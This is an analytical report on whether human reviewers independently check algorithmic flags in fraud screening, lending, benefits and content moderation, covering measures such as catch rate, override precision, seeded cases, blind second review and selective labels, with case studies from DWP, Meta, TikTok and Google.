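Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a change in how much evidence people wanted before reporting a target, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The average shift was large but probably somewhat overstated, since smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners too.

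More time or more reviewers may not help. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried slowing people down and having them search in pairs, and neither improved detection. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. A majority vote makes an error more likely when each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

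Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment that more closely resembles a work queue. On a commercial labelling platform, 290 people competed for small prizes by classifying images of blood cells. A third of the images were *seeded cases*, which have a known correct answer, and participants got feedback only on those. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the seeded cases were also cancerous, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half of the seeded cases were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, although the share of cancerous cells in the other images was still 20%.

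It is less clear what happens in moderation and fraud queues. The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used letters, shapes, objects, baggage and medical images, and Epping and colleagues mention fraud and policy violations only to explain why their research matters. The effect may also depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also cite classification experiments without feedback in which the effect reversed, and people began to count milder cases as targets. A moderator who rarely hears whether a decision was right might therefore become stricter as violations get rarer.

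If the effect does carry over, it may also apply to the system's mistakes. When a system is right in 97 cases out of 100, wrong flags are the rare target for its reviewer. The experiments suggest that the reviewer would then miss many of them, even with good intentions and enough time. This is an extrapolation, but it would explain why reviewers sometimes approve wrong flags without being lazy or pressured by managers.

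### The numbers PixSim's authors had to assume

Anyone planning a review step needs to know how long a review takes and how often the reviewer is right. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, needed both figures to simulate fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In the simulation, if no analyst has made a decision by then, the transfer goes through and the bank can't reverse it.

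The researchers matched much of the simulator to central bank data, but had to assume how the analysts perform. They set the median review at six minutes and note that there is "no public source" for it. They also assumed that analysts stop 85% of the fraudulent transfers they review when a thief has taken over the account, but only 55% when a fraudster has talked the customer into paying, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate ones. Because they assumed that some reviews take much longer than six minutes, the mean is about 7.2 minutes, and the 10,000 daily flags would need 200 reviewers instead of the 167 needed if reviews averaged six minutes.

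Under these assumptions, 52% of alerts expired before anyone decided them when analyst hours were spread evenly over the day, compared with 2% when the same hours were scheduled to match the pattern of arrivals. The researchers also compared a fixed rule, which blocks the highest-scoring cases and sends the next highest to analysts, with a queue-aware rule, which sends fewer cases as the queue grows. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule. With three analysts, they lost a little under a third under either rule, and 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. The best threshold for a well-staffed team may therefore work poorly after job cuts.

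The simulated analysts' accuracy depends on the type of fraud but not on the length of the queue, so an overloaded team leaves alerts unreviewed but judges the rest as well as before. A real team might speed up rather than leave alerts unreviewed, as the 28 reviewers do when they give every case one minute. To estimate how many more errors that would cause, the researchers would need to measure how accuracy changes with time per case.

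## How to measure whether reviewers judge for themselves

The agreement rate is easy to calculate from the log, but a high rate may come from careful reviewers or from people who never look. Even reviewers who overrule the machine can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a fraud system flags 1,000 payments, of which 990 are fraudulent and 10 are honest, and recommends refunding them all. Anna investigates each one. She clears 9 of the 10 honest payments, but also 10 fraudulent ones after hearing a convincing story. Ben has heard that auditors distrust reviewers who never disagree, so he also clears 19 payments, without looking at any of them.

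| | Anna | Ben (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned, out of 10 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Right flags overturned, out of 990 | 10 | 18.8 |
| Agreement rate | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 1.9% |
| Override precision | 47% | 1% |

The agreement rate depends only on how many recommendations a reviewer overturns, so it is the same for Anna and Ben, who each overturn 19. The catch rate differs between them because it depends on which recommendations they overturn. *Override precision*, the share of overrides that turn out to be right, also differs. Anna's is 9 out of 19, while Ben's is 1%, the same as the machine's error rate, because he picks at random.

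Each figure can mislead on its own. A reviewer who overturned every flag would have a 100% catch rate, and one whose only override all year corrected a glaring mistake would have 100% override precision.

Anna leaves 11 errors (one honest payment refunded and 10 frauds let through), while the machine alone would have left 10. A reviewer whose override precision is below 50% adds more errors than they remove. Anna may still be worth having if refunding an honest payment costs the shop more than missing a fraud, but her results show that a reviewer can judge independently without improving the outcome much.

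*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about generative models in software development, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing, which is right given enough cases. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 60% chance that 50 flags contain no mistakes, and that chance falls to 5% at about 300 flags. A high override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful either, as Ben shows, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well.

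Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and asking the reviewers is unlikely to help. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants using a risk score. Participants could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not adjust their reliance on the score to how well it performed, regardless of how the researchers presented it. These were laypeople, so loan officers might do better, but a bank would have to test that. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that agencies should produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

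### Seeded cases

To measure the catch rate, a tester attaches a wrong recommendation to a seeded case (one with a known answer), puts it in the queue with ordinary cases, and records whether the reviewer overturns it. Some seeded cases should carry a correct recommendation, or a reviewer could score perfectly by overturning anything that looks like a test. The software also has to stop decisions on seeded cases from taking effect. *Human review*, part of the audit material from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, lists a related option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

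The tester can also give reviewers seeded cases without any machine output, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes as a test of competence. Comparing the two results helps explain a low catch rate. If reviewers find 80% of the errors on their own but only 20% when they see the machine's verdict, they can do the job but defer to the machine. If they find 20% either way, they more likely lack skill or information.

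Suppose a team reviews 50 seeded errors and catches none. At six minutes each, the test has taken five hours of reviewing, plus the work of preparing the cases. The team's true catch rate need not be zero, because reviewers who catch a few errors in every hundred could easily miss 50 in a row. If the catch rate is *p*, the chance of missing all 50 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the upper bound:

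$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

If a team catches none of 50 seeded errors, its true catch rate is probably below about 6%, low enough to conclude that the review step corrects almost no errors of the kind tested. Dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors gives a quick estimate of this upper limit when reviewers catch none. If the team had caught 45 of the 50, its true rate would probably be between 79% and 96%.

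The same test is much weaker evidence about individual reviewers. If ten reviewers share the 50 cases, each gets five, and someone who misses all five could still have a catch rate as high as 45%. The calculation also assumes that the seeded cases are drawn independently from the machine's mistakes, so ten copies of one doctored invoice are closer to one test than to ten.

The main weakness of seeding is that testers can only plant mistakes they know about, and those are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody has noticed. Seeding also makes errors more common. If the machine is wrong once in 100 flags, adding 50 seeded errors to 5,000 flags roughly doubles the error rate. Reviewers may then miss a smaller share of errors, as participants did in the blood-cell experiment by Epping and colleagues, and so do better in the test than on an ordinary day.

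### A second reviewer who knows nothing

A *blind second review* tests reviewers on real cases. A second person decides each case from the same evidence, without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's decision. Mixing flagged and unflagged cases keeps the second reviewer from inferring the machine's output, which they could do if they received only flagged cases.

When a reviewer approves the machine's mistake, the case counts as an agreement. Rechecking only the overrides, which may look riskier, would therefore miss it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for this reason.

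If the first reviewers agreed with the machine in 99% of a sample and blind reviewers reached the machine's result in only 90%, the gap suggests that the recommendation influenced the first group. That influence wasn't necessarily harmful, because the machine may have been right where the blind reviewers differed from it. Two blind reviewers will also sometimes disagree with each other, so someone more senior, or a panel, has to settle the disputed cases before anyone counts errors.

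The method takes a lot of staff time when the machine is rarely wrong. Ben's 981 agreements contain about 10 wrong flags. Reviewing 100 of them again would take ten hours of staff time and still leave about a one-in-three chance of finding no mistakes. Second reviewers would need to go through about 5,000 flags to see 50 real errors. The tester can find more errors per flag by oversampling the scores at which the machine is least reliable, but would then need to weight the results to match the whole queue.

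Blind second review cannot reveal mistakes that both reviewers make. If the file leaves out the fact that would clear the customer, the second reviewer will probably reach the same wrong answer as the first.

### Hiding the score

An organisation can measure how much a score influences reviewers by hiding it in a random selection of cases. The random selection makes the two groups otherwise alike on average. If reviewers refund 98% of flagged payments when they see the score and 85% when they don't, showing it has changed at least 13 decisions in every 100. If the two rates are equal, reviewers may be ignoring the score, or they may be following the flag itself, which they can infer from the case being in their queue.

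In another version, the tester changes the score, for example showing a 68 as a 74, to see how closely decisions follow it. A false score on a live application could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, so it is safer to use closed cases or an experiment with volunteers, as researchers have done with fraud analysts. In either version, the tester can tell whether the score improves decisions only if they also know the right answers.

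*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends a third arrangement, in which reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's. The organisation can then count how often reviewers switch to the machine's answer, how many of those switches correct a mistake, and how many introduce one. This adds little work beyond an extra click, but a reviewer in a hurry can enter "fraud" as the initial judgement every time, knowing that most flagged cases are fraud.

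The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to select risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. None of the staff who review these requests see the risk rating or know that the model made the referral, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025. DWP also sends them randomly chosen requests that the model rated low risk, to guard against confirmation bias and to look for missed fraud. Staff refused high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random comparison sample.

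Staff could not see the rating, so they can't simply have copied it. Their decisions also differed systematically from the model's. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's referrals at only 0.58 times the younger group's rate. If staff had refused everything in the queue, the two refusal rates would have been equal. It would also help to know how many cases in the queue were chosen at random, because if few were, a referral is itself a strong hint that the model flagged the case.

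DWP counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused payment, so wrongly refusing a claimant raises the model's apparent accuracy. DWP's figures therefore cannot show whether the refusals were right. A blind second review of refusals would help to check them.

The campaign group Foxglove found a similar arrangement in another DWP fraud system. According to its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, caseworkers there receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. After three years of inquiries, the group could not prove that the algorithm made any decisions on claims.

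### Times and comparisons between colleagues

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because most review software already records it. Auditors can learn more from it by looking at how it varies between cases. Reviewers who weigh evidence usually need longer for a contradictory file than for a clear one, so spending 20 seconds on every case is more suspicious than a short average. A short average is weaker evidence because an experienced reviewer may recognise a familiar fraud in 20 seconds.

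Comparing reviewers with each other also takes little work if the queue assigns cases at random. Suppose ten reviewers each get 1,000 flags and overturn 19 on average. If they all applied the same standard, most would overturn between about 10 and 28, so a reviewer who overturns 60 and one who overturns none are almost certainly applying different standards. The comparison doesn't show whose standard is better. Similar rates are also weak evidence that reviewers judge for themselves, because ten reviewers who ratify every flag would have identical rates. If difficult cases go to senior staff, the comparison is unfair, and switching to random assignment would mean giving up that specialisation.

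### What happened after an override

EU capital rules require banks that rate borrowers with their own models to check overrides against outcomes. Under the rules, quoted in a question and answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), these banks must document every override and who was responsible, then analyse how the loans performed, including a separate assessment for each person who overrode ratings.

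The analysis can show whether overrides went too far, as well as whether they went in the right direction. Suppose the model predicts that 6% of a group of borrowers will default, officers upgrade them to a rating that implies 2%, and 4% default. The officers were right that the model overestimated the risk, but they overcorrected. It makes little sense to judge a single override this way, because a loan with a 30% risk of default will probably be repaid, even though making it may have been a bad decision.

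Outcomes also arrive late. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud screening at Stripe, Manapat, who was a manager there, describes waiting about 60 days for cardholders to dispute payments. For loans, the wait can be years. A recorded outcome is also only a proxy for what the reviewer was judging. For example, some victims never notice a fraudulent charge, and some customers dispute a purchase they made. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) examines this problem in detail.

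### The outcomes nobody sees

A bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a shop rarely finds out whether a blocked payment was honest. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain why outcomes are known for only some decisions. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether they return, but it cannot learn whether a detained defendant would have returned. Green and Chen therefore had to build their bail score from released defendants only.

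*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses *X* for the recorded information about a person, *Y* for the outcome, and *D* = 1 for cases where a human decision allowed the outcome to be seen. The auditor wants to know P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of repayment among everyone with those characteristics, but the data give P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among those whom someone approved.

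Suppose a model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, but officers approve 100 of them and 90 repay. If the model was wrong about anyone who would have repaid, the officers' override precision is 90%. Their catch rate, the share of the model's mistakes they corrected, is unknown because nobody can tell how many of the 900 applicants they refused would have repaid. It could be anywhere from 9% (90 out of 990), if all of them would have, to 100%, if none would have. A bank could therefore report truthfully that 90% of overrides were right without knowing whether its officers had missed hundreds of good borrowers.

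Statistical adjustment can narrow that range only with further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports ranges instead of single estimates when decision-makers see information that the data don't record. A single estimate is possible if, among cases with the same recorded information, the decision is unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case has some chance of approval. One of the main reasons to have an officer is to use soft information, such as the reason for a gap in income, but doing so breaks the first condition.

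This problem is less serious in content moderation, because another person can still read a removed post and decide whether it broke the rules. *Ground(less) Truth* therefore treats labels that people assign as independent of the earlier decision. But the second reader's opinion then has to serve as the truth.

### What chance can recover

The most direct remedy is to approve some refused cases at random. Suppose the bank lent to 45 of the 900 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 9 repaid. It could then estimate that 20% of the 900, or 180 people, would have repaid. Adding the 90 whom the officers approved gives 270 mistakes by the model, of which the officers caught a third. With only 45 loans the estimate is rough, and the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 48%, but that range is much narrower than the 9% to 100% possible without the random loans.

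Manapat describes how Stripe did this with payments that its model would have blocked. In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 payments score above the threshold, Stripe lets a random 5% through, and 1,000 of those 5,000 are legitimate. Each released payment represents 20, so about 20,000 of the 100,000 were legitimate. A cheaper design releases more payments near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores. Each released payment is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of release. A payment with a 1-in-5 chance counts as five, but one with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000, so a single odd case can distort the result. Releasing more payments makes the estimate more precise but also lets through more fraud.

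Such a test measures the model, so to measure the reviewers, the organisation has to draw its sample from cases they have already confirmed, without telling them which ones it will release. The possible harm varies by sector. A shop can set a monthly budget for the fraud it deliberately lets through, but a bank that lends to people it expects to default may harm the borrowers as well as itself, and a platform should not put credible threats back online to run a test.

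Randomly assigning cases to reviewers recovers less information, but nobody has to approve a case against their judgement. Suppose two loan officers each get 1,000 randomly assigned applications that the model would refuse. The stricter officer approves 100, of which 10 default. The more lenient one approves 200, of which 30 default. If the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did, the additional 100 loans produced 20 defaults, so the bank learns that applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve default at about 20%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier research that used differences in leniency between bail judges in this way, because cases were assigned to the judges almost at random.

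The calculation fails if the officers look for different things and neither is simply more lenient than the other. It also gives no information about the 800 applicants in each group whom even the lenient officer refused. If both officers follow the model closely, they both refuse nearly all the applicants.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree, on the assumption that they are right. That may be reasonable for training a model on the work of independent experts, but it can't test whether reviewers are just ratifying the machine's decisions, because people who copy the machine also agree consistently.

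### Records an outside auditor should request

An auditor should ask for case-level records before summaries, because a reported agreement rate can't be broken down afterwards. Some of these records should exist, at least in the UK, because the regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to record how a person was involved in a decision in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The ICO also says that ad hoc spot checks aren't meaningful involvement, since the decisions nobody checks remain fully automated.

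| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every reviewed case, with the machine's output, the reviewer, times and final decision | Override rates by reviewer, score and time of day, and whether difficult cases get more time |
| Thresholds, queue rules and assignment rules, with the dates of changes | Which mistakes could reach a reviewer, and whether comparisons between reviewers are fair |
| The review screen as it looked at the time | Whether reviewers saw the score, and what other evidence they had |
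| Written reasons for agreements as well as overrides | Whether reviewers cite facts from the case or paste a standard phrase |
| The later history of each override | Whether it took effect or a manager reversed it |
| Seeded cases, with the answers and how testers chose them | The catch rate, and whether the test was realistic |
| Blind second reviews, with the sampling method and all disagreements | How many mistakes the first reviewers confirmed |
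| Repayments, disputes and other outcomes, linked to cases | Override precision where the loan or payment went ahead |
| Random approvals, with each case's chance of selection | How many refusals or blocks were probably wrong |
| Caseloads, speed targets and bonus rules | Whether reviewers had time to disagree, and whether it cost them anything |

Organisations often ask for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the machine, which makes agreeing quicker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reasons whether the reviewer agrees or overrides. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends analysing what happened after each override to check whether reviewers could in fact alter outcomes.

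Public agencies may refuse some requests on security grounds. DWP withheld the scale of use and most technical details from its official record of its advances model, published in December 2025, under the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. An agency has good reason not to tell fraudsters which features raise their score, but disclosing what share of seeded errors its staff catch seems less likely to help them.

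If an organisation has never run any of these tests, the auditor can ask for the test with 50 seeded errors first. It takes about five hours of review and, unlike a test based on loan outcomes, gives a result within days.

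## First review of flagged posts on large platforms

Large platforms don't appear to publish how often their moderators catch mistakes. The evidence on whether moderators judge flagged posts for themselves comes from former employees, lawsuits, a few experiments, individual cases that became public, and statistics required by EU law.

*Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, reports that many moderators work for contractors in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, and that the posts that algorithms leave for them are often the most complex and distressing.

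### Less than 30 seconds a post

Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor*, which The Verge published in February 2019, is still one of the most detailed accounts of a moderator's job. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. Moderators there decided whether a post broke Facebook's rules and, if so, which one. Each decision took less than 30 seconds, and a moderator made up to 400 a day. Moderators had to know both the public rules and a second document of about 15,000 words on difficult questions.

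Each week a colleague checked a sample of the moderator's decisions, and Facebook's own staff reviewed some of the colleague's checks. The target was 95% accuracy. A correct removal still counted as an error if the moderator had picked the wrong rule.

A moderator's "accuracy" score measures how often their decisions match those of a second reader, the checker. A company with thousands of moderators has good reason to want consistency, but the score can't distinguish moderators who judge each post from those who simply confirm the machine's flags. Suppose the checkers agree with the machine on 96 of every 100 flagged posts. A moderator who confirms every flag without reading the posts scores 96% and meets the target. Another who reads every post carefully but disagrees with the checkers on six scores 94% and misses it, even if some of those six decisions were right.

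The TikTok moderator Candie Frazier described time pressure similar to that at Facebook's contractor in a complaint filed in California in December 2021. She alleged that moderators worked shifts of up to 12 hours, had no more than 25 seconds per video, and watched three to ten videos at once. Her allegations, like Newton's account, are several years old.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. He didn't separate wrong removals from missed violations, or cases where the moderator followed an automated decision from cases where they didn't. It is also hard to find out afterwards why a moderator made a decision. In the 2022 case *Reclaiming Arabic Words*, Meta told the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its decisions on posts, that it did not require moderators to record their reasons.

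### When the moderator can see the model's opinion

Public descriptions of moderators' work rarely mention whether the screen shows the machine's score or the rule a post may have broken. Even without these details, moderators who review only machine-flagged posts know that each one was flagged as a possible violation. Researchers have studied the effect of giving reviewers more information than this, but mostly outside the big social networks.

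The best evidence that a visible flag changes decisions comes from Wikipedia. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) examines a tool that highlights edits whose damage score exceeds a threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a jump in how often editors undo them must come largely from the flag. Editors undid flagged edits more often, especially those by established users. Other editors were also less likely to reverse these decisions, so the flags don't seem to have made the decisions worse. Some of the effect may come from attention rather than deference, because editors are more likely to open a highlighted edit. Wikipedia's moderators are also volunteers without quotas.

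The 2022 paper on video reviews cited earlier for its flagging rates also tested showing a model's predictions to professional reviewers. The screen marked the parts of a video where the model predicted a violation and showed which rule was involved. Reviewers made better decisions and marked violations more precisely in about the same time. These hints may have helped because they showed reviewers where to look but still left them to watch the scene. But average quality can improve even if reviewers follow most of the wrong hints, as long as wrong hints are rare.

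Calabrese and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, gave real-world moderators explanations of why a post was hateful. Generic explanations made no difference to their speed, and moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations, which identified what in the post broke the rule, cut decision time by 7.4%. That saving is useful to a platform, but the result is ambiguous because a persuasive explanation would also help moderators accept flags faster without properly checking them. None of the three studies set out to measure how many wrong flags moderators catch.

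### One speech, 45 flags and two verdicts

On 16 May 2023 a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a politician speaking in Pakistan's parliament. He referred to a myth that the ancient Egyptians sacrificed people to stop the Nile from flooding, and recalled saying that Pakistan would not heal until public officials, including the military, were hanged. He included himself among those to be sacrificed. According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's systems flagged the post 45 times between June and September.

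"At-scale" moderators, who work through the ordinary queue, reviewed only two of the 45 reports. The first review found no violation, but the second found that the post broke the rule against inciting violence. The post stayed up because the outlet's account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an additional review. Meta's policy experts then cleared the post, and the Board agreed with them in April 2024. If the account had not been in the programme, the second review would presumably have led Meta to remove a news report on a parliamentary speech in the run-up to an election.

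Two conscientious people could disagree because the rule prohibited calls for lethal violence, but Meta's internal guidance exempted posts that reported such calls to inform others. Meta told the Board that moderators working at scale can find it difficult to tell credible threats from rhetoric, and that its experts reached their view by considering the context in more detail. The experts also drew on the whole speech, while a moderator working at the pace Newton described in Phoenix would have had time for about a twentieth of the video.

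The first reviewer clearly didn't confirm the flag. It is unclear from the case whether the second reviewer weighed the speech and took it literally or just confirmed the machine's suggestion. The reviewers' disagreement shows that the result depended on which moderator got the post.

Even when moderators agree, their decision may be wrong. In an earlier case about a news report on the Taliban, two reviewers found that the post broke Meta's rules, but the Oversight Board decided that the rules allowed it. The Board took the reviewers' agreement as a sign that moderators didn't understand the rules well.

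Moderators also leave up posts that Meta's experts would remove. An accusation of blasphemy in Pakistan can endanger the accused. In a case about one such accusation, several reviewers cleared a post that users had repeatedly reported. The Oversight Board noted that the reviewers' internal guidance explicitly covered such accusations. Experts saw the post only after it was selected by a separate system that looks for posts with a large potential audience.

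The same system picked out a documentary about child abuse that had about 21.8 million views. Over the previous 18 months, 67 users had reported it, and both automated and human reviews had cleared it. Meta's policy team removed it, but in *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024), a majority of the Oversight Board held that it should have stayed up because it was newsworthy. The ordinary moderators had therefore reached the outcome the majority wanted, although Meta's experts thought they had misapplied the rule. Such a case would be hard to seed into a queue as a test of moderators, because the correct answer is disputed.

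The Board picks cases because they are difficult or important, so they can't be used to estimate how often moderators err.

### Ten comments at AOL

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared a machine's decisions with those of professional moderators on ten real comments from AOL. AOL's comment sections run on OpenWeb's software, which either published a comment immediately or held it for approval. In both cases, a moderator then made the final decision. The sample included two comments each of violence, doxxing (publishing private information about someone), hate speech, sexual content and personal attacks.

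| | Moderator published it | Moderator blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| System published it first (7 comments) | 4 | 3 |
| System held it (3 comments) | 1 | 2 |

The moderators' decisions matched the system's on six of the ten comments. They matched on all four comments in the violence and personal attack categories and on neither of the two classed as hate speech. These moderators were sometimes stricter than the system and sometimes more lenient, so they were evidently not copying it.

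The 60% figure comes from only ten comments, too few to give an agreement rate for the platform. OpenWeb and the researchers chose them as typical examples of each category, so the sample may lack the clear-cut cases that fill an ordinary queue. Given how many comments each side published, they would have agreed on half by chance. The system also holds a comment to get a moderator's decision, not to recommend blocking it, so a moderator who approves a held comment isn't necessarily contradicting the system. Barnoy doesn't report what the moderators could see of the system's output, though they may have been able to infer it from whether a comment was already live.

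OpenWeb also asked 863 registered users about the comments, without telling them what the system or the moderators had decided. The users chose to leave up 66% of the comments, compared with 70% for the system and 50% for the moderators. In about a third of their decisions to publish, users said the comment was toxic but not toxic enough to remove, so much of the disagreement was about how toxic a comment must be before it is removed. Barnoy sensibly treats none of the three as the correct standard, so the study can't give a catch rate or show which overrides were improvements.

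### The fathers who photographed their sons for a doctor

In child abuse cases a platform needs a precise standard for what counts as a violation, because a confirmed flag leads to a report to the authorities. Kashmir Hill described two such cases in the New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom she calls Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before an emergency video consultation, and a doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's Android phone backed the pictures up to Google. Two days later Google disabled his account for "harmful content", and he lost his email, contacts, photos and phone number.

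Platforms find most known abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of earlier ones. New photographs aren't in any database, so Google uses a model to recognise them. Hill reports that after such a flag a human moderator would have checked that the photographs met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google then searched the rest of the account and, as federal law requires, reported Mark to the US clearing house for such cases.

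The San Francisco police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. In Houston, another father had photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request, and the police cleared him too. Google restored neither account. It defended its decision on Mark by explaining that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures, and that they had later found a video in his account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which they also considered a problem. (Hill reports that Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like an innocent family moment.)

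Google's reviewers seem to have looked at the photographs. Google told the Guardian that medical experts had trained them to recognise rashes and similar conditions, but that it didn't consult medical experts on individual cases. The reviewers didn't have the nurse's request or the prescription, which would have explained the photographs, and nobody asked for them before Google closed the account. A second reviewer who saw the same image without knowing the first decision could easily have made the same mistake.

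We can't tell from two cases how often this happens. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021, according to Hill, and most of those decisions may well have been right. Wrongly clearing a real abuser leaves a child in danger, so reviewers have a strong reason to confirm the flag in doubtful cases. There is less reason to close the account without first asking the parent for an explanation, although the warning could give an abuser time to destroy evidence.

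### What the platforms count

Platforms operating in the EU must send the European Commission a record of every decision to remove or restrict a post, and the Commission publishes these records in its *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026 the database listed 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. The platforms labelled 43% of these decisions fully automated and the other 57% either partially automated or made by people.

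The overall percentage is a poor guide to social media because, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the database also covers online marketplaces and app stores. Unsafe or prohibited products are the second most common type of violation in the database. *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, draws on an analysis of the same database for major platforms. It reports that machines made 97% of detections on those platforms and took more than half of removal decisions without a person.

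Individual platforms differ much more. TikTok labels most of its decisions fully automated, while X labels almost all of its decisions as manual, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). Facebook and Instagram label none of their decisions fully automated, even though Meta describes extensive automation in its separate transparency reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already noted this contradiction. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared 353 million records from the database's first 100 days with platforms' own reports and found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure.

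The trouble arises partly because platforms classify their own decisions. They fill in one field for whether a machine detected the post and another for how far the decision was automated, as the sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema* shows. A platform might choose "partially automated" because a person confirmed a model's proposal, because a model selected the posts that a person judged, or because software removed copies of a post that a person had judged earlier. These three processes involve very different amounts of human work. The Commission has since introduced a common template for the transparency reports, with content categories that match the database, but the 2026 audit still found inconsistent reporting of automation.

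Even perfectly consistent labels wouldn't show whether moderators think for themselves. A "manual" removal only means that a person took the decision, so Ben's clicks would count as manual. The records also cover only restrictions. If a moderator reads a flagged post, decides the machine was wrong and leaves the post up, the platform has nothing to report, so outsiders can't calculate even an agreement rate. The European Commission acknowledges that the database does not contain the posts, so outsiders can't check the removals either. Researchers would have to request the posts through a separate procedure.

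The law also requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated systems. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. How much this figure reassures depends on who confirmed the decisions. If TikTok counted every removal that nobody successfully contested as correct, the figure would miss wrongful removals that users never complained about. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated about 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Reinstatements were therefore nearly 5% of removals, but these figures include removals by people as well as machines.

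Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) measures wrong removals as a share of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, which gives a more flattering figure than a share of all removals would. It put them at less than 0.1% of hundreds of billions of items in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrong removals. The true number may be far lower, but nobody can work out what share of removals was wrong without knowing the total number of removals.

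### Smaller teams and language models

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. If its automated decisions were as accurate as it claimed they were in the previous half-year, about 2.3 million of the automated removals were wrong.

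Other platforms have cut staff too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), by the counter-terrorism think tank ICCT, lists cuts of an estimated 4,400 contract moderators at Twitter after its 2022 takeover and up to 2,000 at a Spanish contractor after Meta ended its contract. ICCT argues that platforms need trained people to recognise coded extremist jokes and symbols because machines can't do so reliably. That is plausible, but the analysis includes no measurements of how well the remaining moderators or current language models handle such posts.

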